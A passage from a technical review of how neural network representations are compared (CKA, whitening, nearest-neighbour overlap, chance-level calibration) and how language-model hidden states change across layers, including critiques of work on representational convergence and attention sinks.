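Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed the measure that most later studies use, centered kernel alignment (CKA). It first compares the inputs with each other inside each model. Once the columns of $X$ and $Y$ have an average of zero, $XX^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair of inputs in the first model, and $YY^\top$ does the same for the second. With $n$ inputs, both are $n \times n$ matrices, whatever the models' widths. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between them, with each treated as one long list of numbers:

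$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top,\, YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of dot products are proportional, and 0 if no coordinate of $X$ correlates with any coordinate of $Y$. Rotating either space or multiplying all its vectors by the same number doesn't change the score, but stretching some directions more than others changes it.

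Kornblith and colleagues also rewrite the formula in terms of principal components. If $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the components of the two models, written as unit-length patterns over the inputs, and $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are their variances, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

A match between two high-variance components therefore counts far more than a match between two small ones. Suppose two models have only two coordinates each:

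$$X = (10a,\ b), \qquad Y = (10a,\ c)$$

The columns $a$, $b$ and $c$ are centred, orthogonal and of unit length. Both models represent $a$, which might be the length of the prompt. The first also represents $b$ and the second $c$, which are unrelated. The only nonzero entry of $Y^\top X$ is $10a \cdot 10a = 100$, and $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ both have 100 and 1 on the diagonal, so

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2+1}\,\sqrt{100^2+1}} = \frac{10{,}000}{10{,}001} \approx 0.9999$$

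The models differ in one of their two coordinates, but this barely lowers the score. Transformers often have a dominant direction of this kind, so a high CKA between two of them may mostly reflect that direction.

Whitening removes the weighting. It multiplies the hidden states by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix, $\tilde X = X\Sigma_X^{-1/2}$, which gives every direction the same variance. Up to a common factor, the example becomes $\tilde X = (a, b)$ and $\tilde Y = (a, c)$, and

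$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1^2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

Both numbers are correct, because the models share 99% of their variance and half of their directions. However, whitening amplifies directions that contain only noise as much as any others. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz use whitened CKA because variance is much more concentrated in transformers than in state-space models.

Whitening also fails completely if the sample is too small. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure that ignores invertible linear transformations gives the same result for all representations once the width reaches the number of inputs. In whitened CKA, this happens because whitening then places all the inputs at equal distances from each other in every model, so any two models score exactly 1. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz avoid this by estimating $\Sigma$ from 10,000 tokens of general web text and using it to whiten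 smaller sets of facts. This also preserves the shape of each small set, which whitening it separately would erase.

*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) examines how CKA can change under transformations that leave a network's behaviour the same. CKA is sensitive to outliers, for example. If one input lies extremely far from all the others in both models, it dominates both matrices of dot products, and CKA approaches 1 however the models represent the other inputs.

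### Mutual nearest neighbours

The measure that Wolfram and Schein used compares only which inputs are close together. If $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the sets of the $k$ inputs nearest to input $i$ in the first and second model, the score is the average share of neighbours that both models agree on:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A_1\cap B_1| + |A_2\cap B_2| + \dots + |A_n\cap B_n|}{nk}$$

The sets contain inputs rather than vectors, so again the widths can differ. Neither moving a distant outlier further away nor changing the distances while preserving their order has much effect. But the measure is not invariant to global linear transformations, although Ben-Artzy and Schwartz say it is. For example, if the other points are $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, the nearest neighbour of $(0,0)$ is $(1,0)$. Tripling the first coordinate moves $(1,0)$ to $(3,0)$ and makes $(0,2)$ the nearest. A dominant direction can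 therefore influence neighbour overlap too.

A high overlap also doesn't show which property the models share. In the ice-climbing example, many of the neighbours in the earlier pair of layers ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt note in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that common measures of representation similarity often disagree even on whether networks that differ only in their random initialization learn similar representations.

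### Why unrelated representations can score highly

CKA is high even for random numbers when there are more coordinates than inputs. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy and Zylberberg (2024) found that shuffling real brain recordings so they no longer matched the stimuli barely lowered the score.

The average score after such a shuffle has an exact formula, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) give in *From Plato to Aristotle*:

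$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1}$$

PR is the participation ratio measured on the same $n$ inputs. Combined with the approximation for small samples from Chun and colleagues, this gives the chance level for two unrelated models whose coordinates are independent and have equal variance:

| Inputs | Both models of width 1,024 | Both models of width 4,096 |
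|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 2,000 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Real hidden states spread their variance much less evenly, so their chance levels are lower. With 200 inputs and a participation ratio of 20 in both models, chance is 0.10. The chance level depends on how each model spreads its variance, so raw CKA scores aren't directly comparable across widths or architectures. Neighbour overlap is much less affected because its chance level is $k/(n-1)$ at any width, or about 0.05 for ten neighbours among 200 inputs.

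Debiased CKA corrects the formula so that the expected score after a shuffle is zero. With 200 inputs, the shuffled scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.007. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) reports that a popular estimator of CKA is still biased, and that the bias grows with intrinsic dimension. The paper mainly concerns brain recordings, which sample only some of the neurons, whereas researchers can record every coordinate of a language model's representations.

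A more general remedy is to shuffle the pairing of inputs many times and see what scores result. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, take the score $\tau$ that only 5% of the shuffles exceed and rescale the observed score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

The calibrated score is 0 for anything within the range of chance and still 1 for a perfect match.

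Searching for the best-matching layers inflates scores further. A model with 32 layers and one with 42 have 1,344 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,344 chance scores will be well above the average. Deeper models have more pairs, so they appear more similar to any other model. When the reported score is a maximum over pairs, Gröger and colleagues also recompute the maximum in each shuffle.

### Sixteen models on 800 reasoning problems

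Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, applied these measures to reasoning. They tested 16 instruction-tuned language models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K (mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (commonsense completion). They recorded the hidden states at the last prompt token and computed linear CKA for all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models. They used the two largest models as a check on scale.

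A problem counted as hard if at most four of the 14 models solved it, and as easy if at least ten did. That gave 201 hard and 224 easy problems.

| Comparison | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Hard problems, all benchmarks | 0.897 |
| Easy problems, all benchmarks | 0.830 |
| Hard mathematics problems | 0.76 |
| Easy mathematics problems | 0.89 |
| Layers before the decision | 0.875 |
| Layers after the decision | 0.274 |
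| Trained models, all problems | 0.612 |
| Untrained models, all problems | 0.864 |

The models' representations were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong, except in mathematics, where they were less alike on those problems. The overall gap persisted when Usama and Chang included the two largest models (0.901 and 0.839). It was larger among four base models, which have had no instruction tuning. The paper reports that gap as 0.117, but the scores it gives, 0.962 and 0.827, differ by 0.135.

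The "decision" is the first layer at which a probe can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. Usama and Chang also tested such probes on other models. The probes were 66% accurate, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate. Removing the probe's subspace changed only 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in another. Usama and Chang conclude that models share a way of encoding problems but not a way of reasoning about them, and that the shared information about correctness is "epiphenomenal", meaning it has no effect on the answer.

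The most informative result is that networks with random weights, which can't reason, scored 0.864, about as high as the trained models did on hard and easy problems. Neighbour overlap, which has a low chance level, was higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). Much of the similarity therefore comes from the inputs and the networks' shared design, and a raw CKA near 0.9 isn't evidence of a shared learned representation. Usama and Chang infer that training makes models diverge. They may be right, but training might instead replace a crude similarity, such as sensitivity to prompt length, with a more meaningful but weaker one.

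The difference between hard and easy problems is harder to interpret. The CKA scores are uncorrected and come from about 200 inputs, with representations thousands of dimensions wide, which can inflate them. Usama and Chang acknowledge this risk and say that centring the data reduces it, but centring is already part of CKA and doesn't remove the chance level. They also recomputed the scores on smaller samples and report a "variance below 0.008". If this is a statistical variance, the standard deviation could be as high as about 0.09, which is more than the 0.067 gap between hard and easy problems.

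Neighbour overlap also shows the gap, at 0.645 for hard problems and 0.584 for easy ones. The paper gives $k$ as 5 in one place and 10 in another, but the overlap expected by chance is at most 0.05 either way. However, both groups mix the four benchmarks in unknown proportions, and every model probably separates mathematics problems from commonsense ones, so a more even mix in one group would make the models look more alike on that group.

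Within single benchmarks, the CKA gaps were +0.110 for ARC-Challenge, +0.084 for TruthfulQA, +0.007 for HellaSwag and −0.122 for GSM8K, with an average of only 0.02. Usama and Chang explain the negative gap on GSM8K by saying that mathematics allows few correct methods, so successful models have to use similar ones. Sample size could also explain it. An average benchmark contributes only about 50 hard and 56 easy problems, and chance levels are higher in small groups. If few science problems were hard and few mathematics problems were easy, chance alone would push the gaps in the observed directions. Even neighbour overlap has a chance level of 0.20 for $k=10$ and $n=50$. The five problems that all 14 models solved gave a CKA of 0.912, but the chance level for five inputs and participation ratios of 3 is already 0.75.

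Usama and Chang suggest that hard problems make attention more diffuse, which would make different models' hidden states more alike. In six models, the entropy of the attention weights rose with difficulty (correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in absolute value). But entropy also tends to rise with the number of tokens a model can attend to, so longer prompts could produce the same correlation.

The fall from 0.875 to 0.274 after the decision layer conflicts with another result in the same paper, where CKA is 0.944 in the middle layers and 0.917 in the deep ones. The decision layer may also lie at a different depth in each model, which would lower the score if the comparison paired layers that don't correspond. All these hidden states come from the last prompt token, where the upper layers prepare the first token of the response. Models that open their answers with different words could therefore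 differ there even if they went on to reason identically.

The probe result is also weak. It beats the majority baseline by about three points, and a probe could gain that much by recognizing which benchmark a problem came from, if models score higher on some benchmarks than others. It is also unclear how the transfer worked, because applying one model's probe to another requires a mapping between their spaces, and Usama and Chang don't describe one. Many of the models have different widths, and even at equal widths their coordinates don't correspond.

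The low flip rates also don't show that models ignore the information. The 1.5% rate comes from the five problems that every model solved. If all 14 models were tested, that is 70 answers, of which about one changed. The 5.5% rate is based on 60 to 100 problems in each of eight models. A probe with two outcomes has a single weight vector, so the deleted "subspace" may be one direction. Checking whether the deletion removed the information would require refitting the probe afterward.

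A more basic problem is that a model does not need information about whether its answer will be correct to produce that answer. In the family story, it needs the relations "son" and "sister". It could use a representation of these relations that it shares with other models, without using any signal about its own reliability. Deleting that signal would then change few answers, even though the shared representation determined all of them.

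The claim that models share representations but not reasoning therefore remains untested. A better test would use debiased CKA, equal numbers of hard and easy problems from one benchmark, and untrained models as a baseline for each group. To find out whether two models reason alike, researchers would also have to change the shared part of the models' hidden states, such as an intermediate result, and see whether the models' answers change in the same way.

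### The hypothesis that models converge

Usama and Chang present their results as a limit on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in a 2024 paper of the same name. According to the hypothesis, neural networks trained on different data, for different objectives, and on different kinds of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, the shadows are images and texts, and the models have in common the world that produced them.

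Huh and colleagues offer several reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves less room for models to differ. Larger models can also represent more functions, so they are more likely to find the best solution if there is one, while smaller models arrive at different approximations.

Their main evidence comes from comparing language models with vision models on 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. The language model processes the captions and the vision model the images, and mutual nearest neighbours with $k = 10$ measures how similarly the two models group the pairs. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its groupings matched those of the vision models. Language models with closer matches also did better on HellaSwag and GSM8K. This link to reasoning is only a correlation, since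 stronger language models tend to do better on all of these measures.

The absolute agreement is low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 for one pair of models on this dataset, which fell to 0.008 when the search for neighbours covered 15 million image-caption pairs. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbours may be other vehicles in both models. The overlap can fall in a larger collection because the vision model can match cars in the same pose while the language model matches captions about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but not fine detail. They also found that agreement rises with stronger language models but levels off for recent ones.

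Shi and colleagues point out that part of this drop comes from the measure. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 items but less than a millionth of 15 million, so the larger test is much finer. When Koepke and colleagues let $k$ grow with the collection, the overlap stayed stable. The drop also seems to be much smaller between models of the same kind. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a collection from 256 to 16,384 items, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but the overlap between Pythia models trained from different random seeds hardly changed. Criticism based on images and captions therefore doesn't automatically apply to comparisons among language models.

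### Recalibrating the evidence

Gröger and colleagues repeated the image and caption experiment with 204 pairs of models, using their shuffling method to calibrate the similarity scores. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They propose a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

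*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances. It connects all the inputs in each model by the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that both models share. This overlap also increased with capability after calibration. Requiring the distances along shared links to match weakened the trend, both for the tree and for neighbours. The paper concludes that models converge, both locally and globally, on which inputs are related, and much less on how far apart those inputs are.

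Shi and colleagues found that the minimum spanning tree captures less global structure than it seems to. The tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88% of those that the models shared. Comparing trees therefore mostly gives the same information as neighbour overlap with $k = 1$. The remaining links matched more often than expected by chance, but their agreement had no established trend with model size.

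They also question whether calibration removed the global trend. Gröger and colleagues calibrate the highest score over all pairs of layers, but the pair with that score may not be the pair with the highest chance level. Suppose one pair scores 0.50 with a chance level of 0.05, and another scores 0.45 with a chance level of 0.40. The 0.50 is then calibrated against a threshold near 0.40, which reduces it to 0.17. Calibrated against its own pair's chance level, it would have been 0.47. If larger models have some layers with a higher participation ratio, this extra reduction grows with model size.

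The thresholds followed the highest chance level in all four families of language models that Shi and colleagues tested. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and CKA with the vision models, before and after calibrating the maximum.

| Language models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

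With debiased CKA, calibration moved these correlations by at most 0.06. The calibrated trend also kept its original sign in every family at a fixed layer, whether the middle or the last. But a mismatch between layers can't be the whole explanation, because the trend for LLaMA-1 also reversed (to −0.88) when Shi and colleagues calibrated each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum.

The trends also depend on preprocessing. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues scaled the vectors to length 1 without clipping, the BLOOMZ trend at middle depth went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Whether models converge on a global geometry is therefore still open, and even the better-supported local trend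 is sensitive to preprocessing.

The hypothesis predicts that two strong models will represent the same problems more similarly than two weak models will. Usama and Chang compare hard and easy problems rather than strong and weak models, so their results don't settle whether this prediction is true. Their 14 smaller models range in accuracy from 24.5% to 70.9%, so the same recordings could test it directly.

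## How representations change from the first layer to the last

In most decoders, early layers combine word fragments and add context, middle layers hold the features that transfer best to other tasks, and late layers shift toward predicting the next token. Several kinds of evidence support this outline. The geometry of the middle layers is more disputed, because one measure drops there while another peaks, and researchers have interpreted both as signs of abstraction.

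### From word fragments to the next token

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed four stages of inference, partly by deleting and swapping layers. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, compares its own models with these stages, which are roughly:

- Detokenization: the model combines neighbouring tokens into words, names and phrases.
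- Feature engineering: it builds features of each token that depend on the context.
- Prediction ensembling: it converts these features into plausible next tokens, with many neurons each contributing to the scores.
- Residual sharpening: it removes features it no longer needs and settles the final probabilities.

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the idea of detokenization to 2022, when Elhage and colleagues found neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which their tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) used interventions to locate this step mainly in the early layers of every architecture tested. A probe at the last fragment of a split word could also predict whether the model would reassemble the word, both for isolated words and for words in Wikipedia sentences. Cross-validation kept all examples of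 a word in the same fold, but the test left out the middle 60% of cases, which makes success and failure easier to separate.

The evidence for the last two stages comes from the feed-forward networks. Some of their neurons raise the scores of particular tokens, and others lower them. In all 11 models Lad and colleagues examined, the vectors these networks add to the residual stream were longest in the final layers.

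The path that hidden states trace from one token to the next also changes shape with depth. In *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) measured the curvature of this path in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the path was straightest around layer 23. In Pythia, curvature was similarly high in all layers early in training, and the dip in the middle layers appeared after about 0.7% of training. A straighter path might make the next state easier to extrapolate. In the straightest layers, curvature predicted how uncertain the model was about the next token, but only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.15 (roughly 2% of the variation).

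King and colleagues also shifted individual hidden states slightly. When they shifted a state along the directions of the recent path, the model's uncertainty changed as curvature changed. Shifts in random directions, or in the directions of greatest variance, did not produce this pattern. This is better evidence than the correlation, but the recent path's directions also carry information about the latest tokens, so shifts along them may affect other things besides curvature.

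### Middle layers and embedding tasks

Skean and colleagues tested how useful each layer's representations are for 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which involve classifying texts, clustering them, reranking search results and judging whether sentences are similar. The models included Pythia and Llama 3 (decoders), BERT (an encoder) and Mamba. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, and the average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%.

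A model has many intermediate layers and only one last layer, so the best intermediate layer would often beat the last one by chance. But the advantage doesn't depend entirely on choosing the layer after seeing the scores. Skean and colleagues also chose layers with DiME, a measure that needs no task labels. It measures how much better two corrupted versions of the same text match than random pairs do. This raised Pythia-410M's average score by 3%.

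These tasks don't test reasoning, since a vector can place a film review among other negative reviews without containing the result of any multi-step inference. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues came closer to testing reasoning with ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and found different patterns across layers with two methods. Linear probes performed best between 25% and 75% of the model's depth and worse in later layers. With the logit lens, accuracy in the larger models stayed nearly flat until about 40% to 60% depth and then rose sharply.

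They conclude that the middle layers suit classification, while generating an answer requires the full depth. The logit lens alone can't establish that generation requires the full depth, because the middle layers may hold the answer in coordinates that the lens can't decode.

The middle layers may also be less abstract than their benchmark scores suggest. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found weak semantic performance at 40% to 60% depth, where shared words influenced the representations most. The representations separated cleanly by meaning only in later layers. Texts on the same topic usually share vocabulary, so a layer could do well on many clustering and classification tasks while relying heavily on wording. This could explain why the middle layers score well on benchmarks despite their weak semantic performance, but testing it would require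 benchmark tasks that control for shared words.

### The dip in prompt entropy

Skean and colleagues measured prompt entropy, which is low when a prompt's token vectors lie along a few directions. In Pythia-410M, entropy fell in the middle layers and rose again toward the output. This dip deepened during training and was deeper in larger Pythia models, up to 1 billion parameters. BERT's entropy stayed high across its layers.

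Their account of Mamba is inconsistent. The caption to their plots groups Mamba with Pythia, as having "pronounced changes" in the middle layers, and describes BERT as more stable, but the main text describes Mamba's curves as "flatter, more uniform" than Pythia's. The published version still contains both statements. Both could be true if Mamba lies between the other two models, and the main text does place it there for entropy. The safest conclusion is that Pythia has a clear dip and BERT does not.

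Skean and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the next token discards irrelevant detail in its middle layers, and that this makes those layers useful. Prompt entropy and task scores were closely related across the layers of Pythia-410M, with a distance correlation of 0.81 (0 means independence and 1 strong dependence). But this result comes from one 24-layer model, and neighbouring layers are not independent observations. Any two curves that bend at mid-depth will be strongly related, whether or not one quantity affects the other.

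### The peak in intrinsic dimension

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found a seemingly opposite pattern. They studied OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, all with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They took 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections, in five batches of 10,000, and recorded the last token's hidden state after every layer.

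Intrinsic dimension was in the tens, far below the width, and it peaked in all five models. In four of them, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. Every model also had a second peak near the end, but only OLMo's was as high as its main peak.

Two controls suggest that the main peak depends on learned language processing. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each collection before cutting it into sequences, intrinsic dimension stayed low at every layer. In Pythia, the peak was absent at the start of training and grew during training. The earliest checkpoint they list is step 512 of 143,000, so this control seems to be a barely trained network rather than an untrained one.

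Repeated words could still affect the size of the peak, as Osman and colleagues' work implies. Cheng and colleagues typically compared the distances to the 32nd and 64th nearest neighbours, which, with 10,000 sequences, puts the border between the two regimes at 64 contexts per last word. A common word such as "the" ends several hundred sequences and most words end only a few, so the estimate mixes variation within words with variation between them. But the shuffled text has the same word frequencies, so repeated words alone can't explain why its peak disappears.

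Probes show what changes around the peak. Cheng and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict properties of sentences from each layer:

| Property | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|
| Number of tokens | Falls sharply from about the start of the peak |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | Falls early, then tends to recover after the peak |
| Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | Reaches its maximum, or close to it, within the peak |
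| Whether two clauses are in the wrong order | Reaches its maximum, or close to it, within the peak |
| Whether a word has been replaced by a random one | Reaches its maximum, or close to it, within the peak |

OPT's peak comes much later than in the other models, and so do the loss of length information and the gain on syntax and meaning. The performance of linear classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments also levelled off within the peak.

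The sentiment and toxicity scores stayed high after the peak, unlike the embedding scores, probably partly because the tasks differ. Clustering uses distances between vectors, which change when late layers add information about the next token. A trained classifier can give little weight to the directions that carry this information. This doesn't fully explain the difference, since linear probes on ARC Easy did get worse in late layers.

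Models tended to predict the next token better when the peak started earlier (a rank correlation of 0.65 between starting layer and average surprisal, $p = 0.01$). They also tended to predict better when the peak was higher, but this correlation was weaker ($-0.46$, $p = 0.09$). These figures use 15 combinations of model and text collection but only five models, so the points are not independent and the $p$-values are too low. A single unusual model such as OPT could also have a large influence on the correlations.

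In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) extended the measurements to multiple-choice questions in 28 transformers. Intrinsic dimension again rose and then fell. In most models, it peaked close to the layer where projecting the hidden state onto the vocabulary first gave a confident answer. This rise and fall was clearest in the output of the feed-forward network, before the model adds it to the residual stream, and was more gradual in the residual stream itself.

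Joshi and colleagues interpret the fall as convergence on a decision. That is plausible, but the answer format alone would produce part of the fall. If the only sensible outputs are "A" and "B", the last layer needs to distinguish little else at that position, whether the model reasoned about the question or guessed. Comparing correct answers with guesses on the same questions would help separate these two explanations.

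### Why entropy can fall while dimension rises

Prompt entropy compares the tokens within one prompt, while Cheng and colleagues compare the last tokens of many prompts. As token representations take in more context, those within a text can become more alike even as different texts become easier to tell apart.

Suppose the vector for token $t$ of prompt $i$ is

$$h_{i,t} = 3c_i + e_t$$

Here $c_i$ represents what the prompt is about and $e_t$ what is specific to the token. All these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. In a prompt of 100 tokens, without centring, the direction $c_i$ accounts for about 90% of the total squared length, so prompt entropy is low. If we instead take one token from each of 50 prompts on different topics, their vectors point in 50 different directions, one for each $c_i$, so the dimension across prompts is high.

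A first-token vector with a very large norm has the same effect for another reason. It dominates prompt entropy but isn't included in measurements that use only last tokens.

The two studies also use different measures, one based on variance and the other on distances between neighbours, but this is probably the less important difference. When Schulte and Rügamer applied both kinds of measure to last tokens, the two curves rose and fell together. Viswanathan and colleagues' findings are also consistent with this, since shuffling the words raised intrinsic dimension within texts but lowered it across them.

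Saying that the middle layers "compress" or "expand" information is misleading without specifying which set of vectors is being measured. Cheng and colleagues note a related disagreement with Valeriani and colleagues, who averaged over the tokens of each sequence and found that semantic information emerged while dimension was falling. Valeriani and colleagues also used a nearest-neighbour classifier and mostly examined models of images and proteins, so the averaging may not be the only cause of the disagreement.

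### Autoregressive training as a cause of the dip

Skean and colleagues attribute the dip mainly to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each element from the ones before it. Part of their evidence comes from image models, which can be trained with or without autoregression. The table combines their findings for text and images.

| Model | Training task | Entropy dip at mid-depth | Middle layers beat the last |
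|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Next token | Yes | Yes |
| BERT | Masked tokens | Little or none | Yes |
| AIM | Next image patch | Yes | Yes |
| AIMv2 | Next image patch and text | Yes | No |
| BEiT | Masked image patches | Yes | No |
| ViT, CLIP, DINOv2, MAE | Other image tasks | Mostly no | No |

AIM, which predicts image patches in sequence, shows the same dip as Pythia, so the dip isn't limited to text. BEiT is an exception because it has a substantial dip without autoregressive training. However, its dip is in dataset entropy, which compares whole images and may not behave like prompt entropy. The models also differ in data, size and design, so the training task isn't the only possible cause.

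The last two columns of the table show that BERT has useful middle layers with little or no dip, while AIMv2 has a dip but no advantage in the middle. The dip is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good intermediate features, which counts against the claim that compression makes middle layers useful.

LLM2Vec converts Llama 3 to bidirectional attention and trains it further to produce embeddings. Prompt entropy was higher than in the original model after unsupervised training but lower after an additional supervised phase, so the direction of attention alone evidently doesn't determine entropy.

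### Residual connections and very long vectors

Skean and colleagues also measured entropy at several points inside each layer. The outputs of attention and the feed-forward network showed only mild compression, and entropy dropped sharply once the model had added them to the residual stream. These measurements don't show what causes the drop. Because the stream carries earlier layers' outputs forward, one unusually large addition can dominate it for many layers.

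Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues followed the very long vector that develops at the first token through six models on 7,500 mathematics problems. Entropy tended to fall when the vector lengthened from one layer to the next, and the changes had an average correlation of −0.9. In Pythia-410M, the vector's length jumped at layer 5 whatever the input. During training, the long vector and the low entropy appeared together, after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps. Toward the output, the other tokens' vectors grow, the first token loses its dominance and entropy rises again.

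The strongest evidence is an intervention on Llama 3 8B that prevented the collapse in entropy. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, the vector grows in more than one step, and removing the dip completely required blocking every step.

This explanation may not account for the dip in entropy that Skean and colleagues reported. They plotted entropy for Pythia-410M on a scale from about 0.6 to 0.9, where 1 is the maximum. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the same model's token vectors lie almost entirely along one direction between layers 5 and 15, which would put entropy near 0. The two teams used different texts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The gap would make sense if Skean and colleagues left out the first token or, as their proofs assume, scaled every vector to length 1. A long first-token vector would then have little effect on entropy, and the milder dip would need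 another explanation.

A language model can predict the next token without its entropy falling almost to zero in the middle layers. In *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026), an ordinary model's entropy fell that far, while a model with narrower middle layers kept a higher entropy.

### Attention sinks

The same long vector is associated with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention although they carry little meaning. The sink is usually the first token. It contributes almost nothing to the attention output, so an attention head with nothing useful to add can attend to it.

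When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues blocked the long vector in Llama 3 8B, the share of heads with a sink at the first token fell from 85–100% to zero. They attribute both sinks and low entropy to this vector. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) supports the link to sinks. It traces the long vector to a single layer and finds that sinks consistently appear in later layers.

But sinks can form without long vectors. A normalization step rescales each hidden state before attention uses it. Standard normalization turns a very long vector into a nearly constant one, which gives attention a stable target. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) tested two alternatives, sandwich normalization and DynamicTanh, and both suppressed the long vectors but left the sinks in place. Long vectors are therefore one way for a transformer to create a sink, and the intervention on Llama 3 shows only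 that the sinks in that model depended on them.

Testing these alternative models could also show whether the long vector causes the collapse in entropy. If it does, they should have sinks but no collapse. If their middle layers still transfer best to other tasks, this would confirm that useful features don't depend on the collapse.

The proposed causes are compatible. In a causal decoder, the first token's hidden state is the same for every text that begins with that token. This may make it a convenient place for a constant vector, which residual connections then carry to later layers. An encoder's first token can attend to the whole text, which may be one reason BERT's profile differs.

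### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models offer another way to separate the training task from the data, because they process text but don't generate it strictly from left to right. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) describes LLaDA, which learns to restore randomly masked tokens and generates text by filling in masks over several steps. Its transformer can attend in both directions. The 8-billion-parameter version performs about as well as Llama 3 8B on 15 standard tasks.

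*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) compares LLaDA with the autoregressive model Qwen2.5 and with Dream-7B, a diffusion model initialised from autoregressive weights. It measured the cosine similarity between neighbouring tokens at each layer. Similarity was uniformly high in LLaDA's early layers. In Qwen2.5 and Dream-7B, the similarity pattern favoured recent tokens at every depth. Skipping layers also harmed Dream-7B much as it did Qwen2.5.

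The study interprets LLaDA's high similarity as a sign of global representations. But without centring, the high similarity could also come from a large offset shared by all tokens. Measuring LLaDA's prompt entropy with and without the first token would allow a more direct comparison with Pythia and BERT.

Dream's later training used a diffusion objective, but its layers still resembled those of an autoregressive model. How a model's representations change across layers can therefore reflect how its training began, so comparing training objectives requires models trained from scratch on the same data.

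## Transformers compared with state-space and hybrid models

Comparing Pythia, a family of transformers, with Mamba, a family of state-space models, is close to a controlled comparison of architectures because both were trained on the Pile, a public text collection, with the same tokenizer and come in similar sizes. Studies of these and other models find that transformers and state-space models spread their hidden states differently but often group the same inputs together. Two of these studies seem to contradict each other, since one finds that Mamba's vectors are widely spread and the other finds that they are almost parallel.

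### Variance in matched pairs

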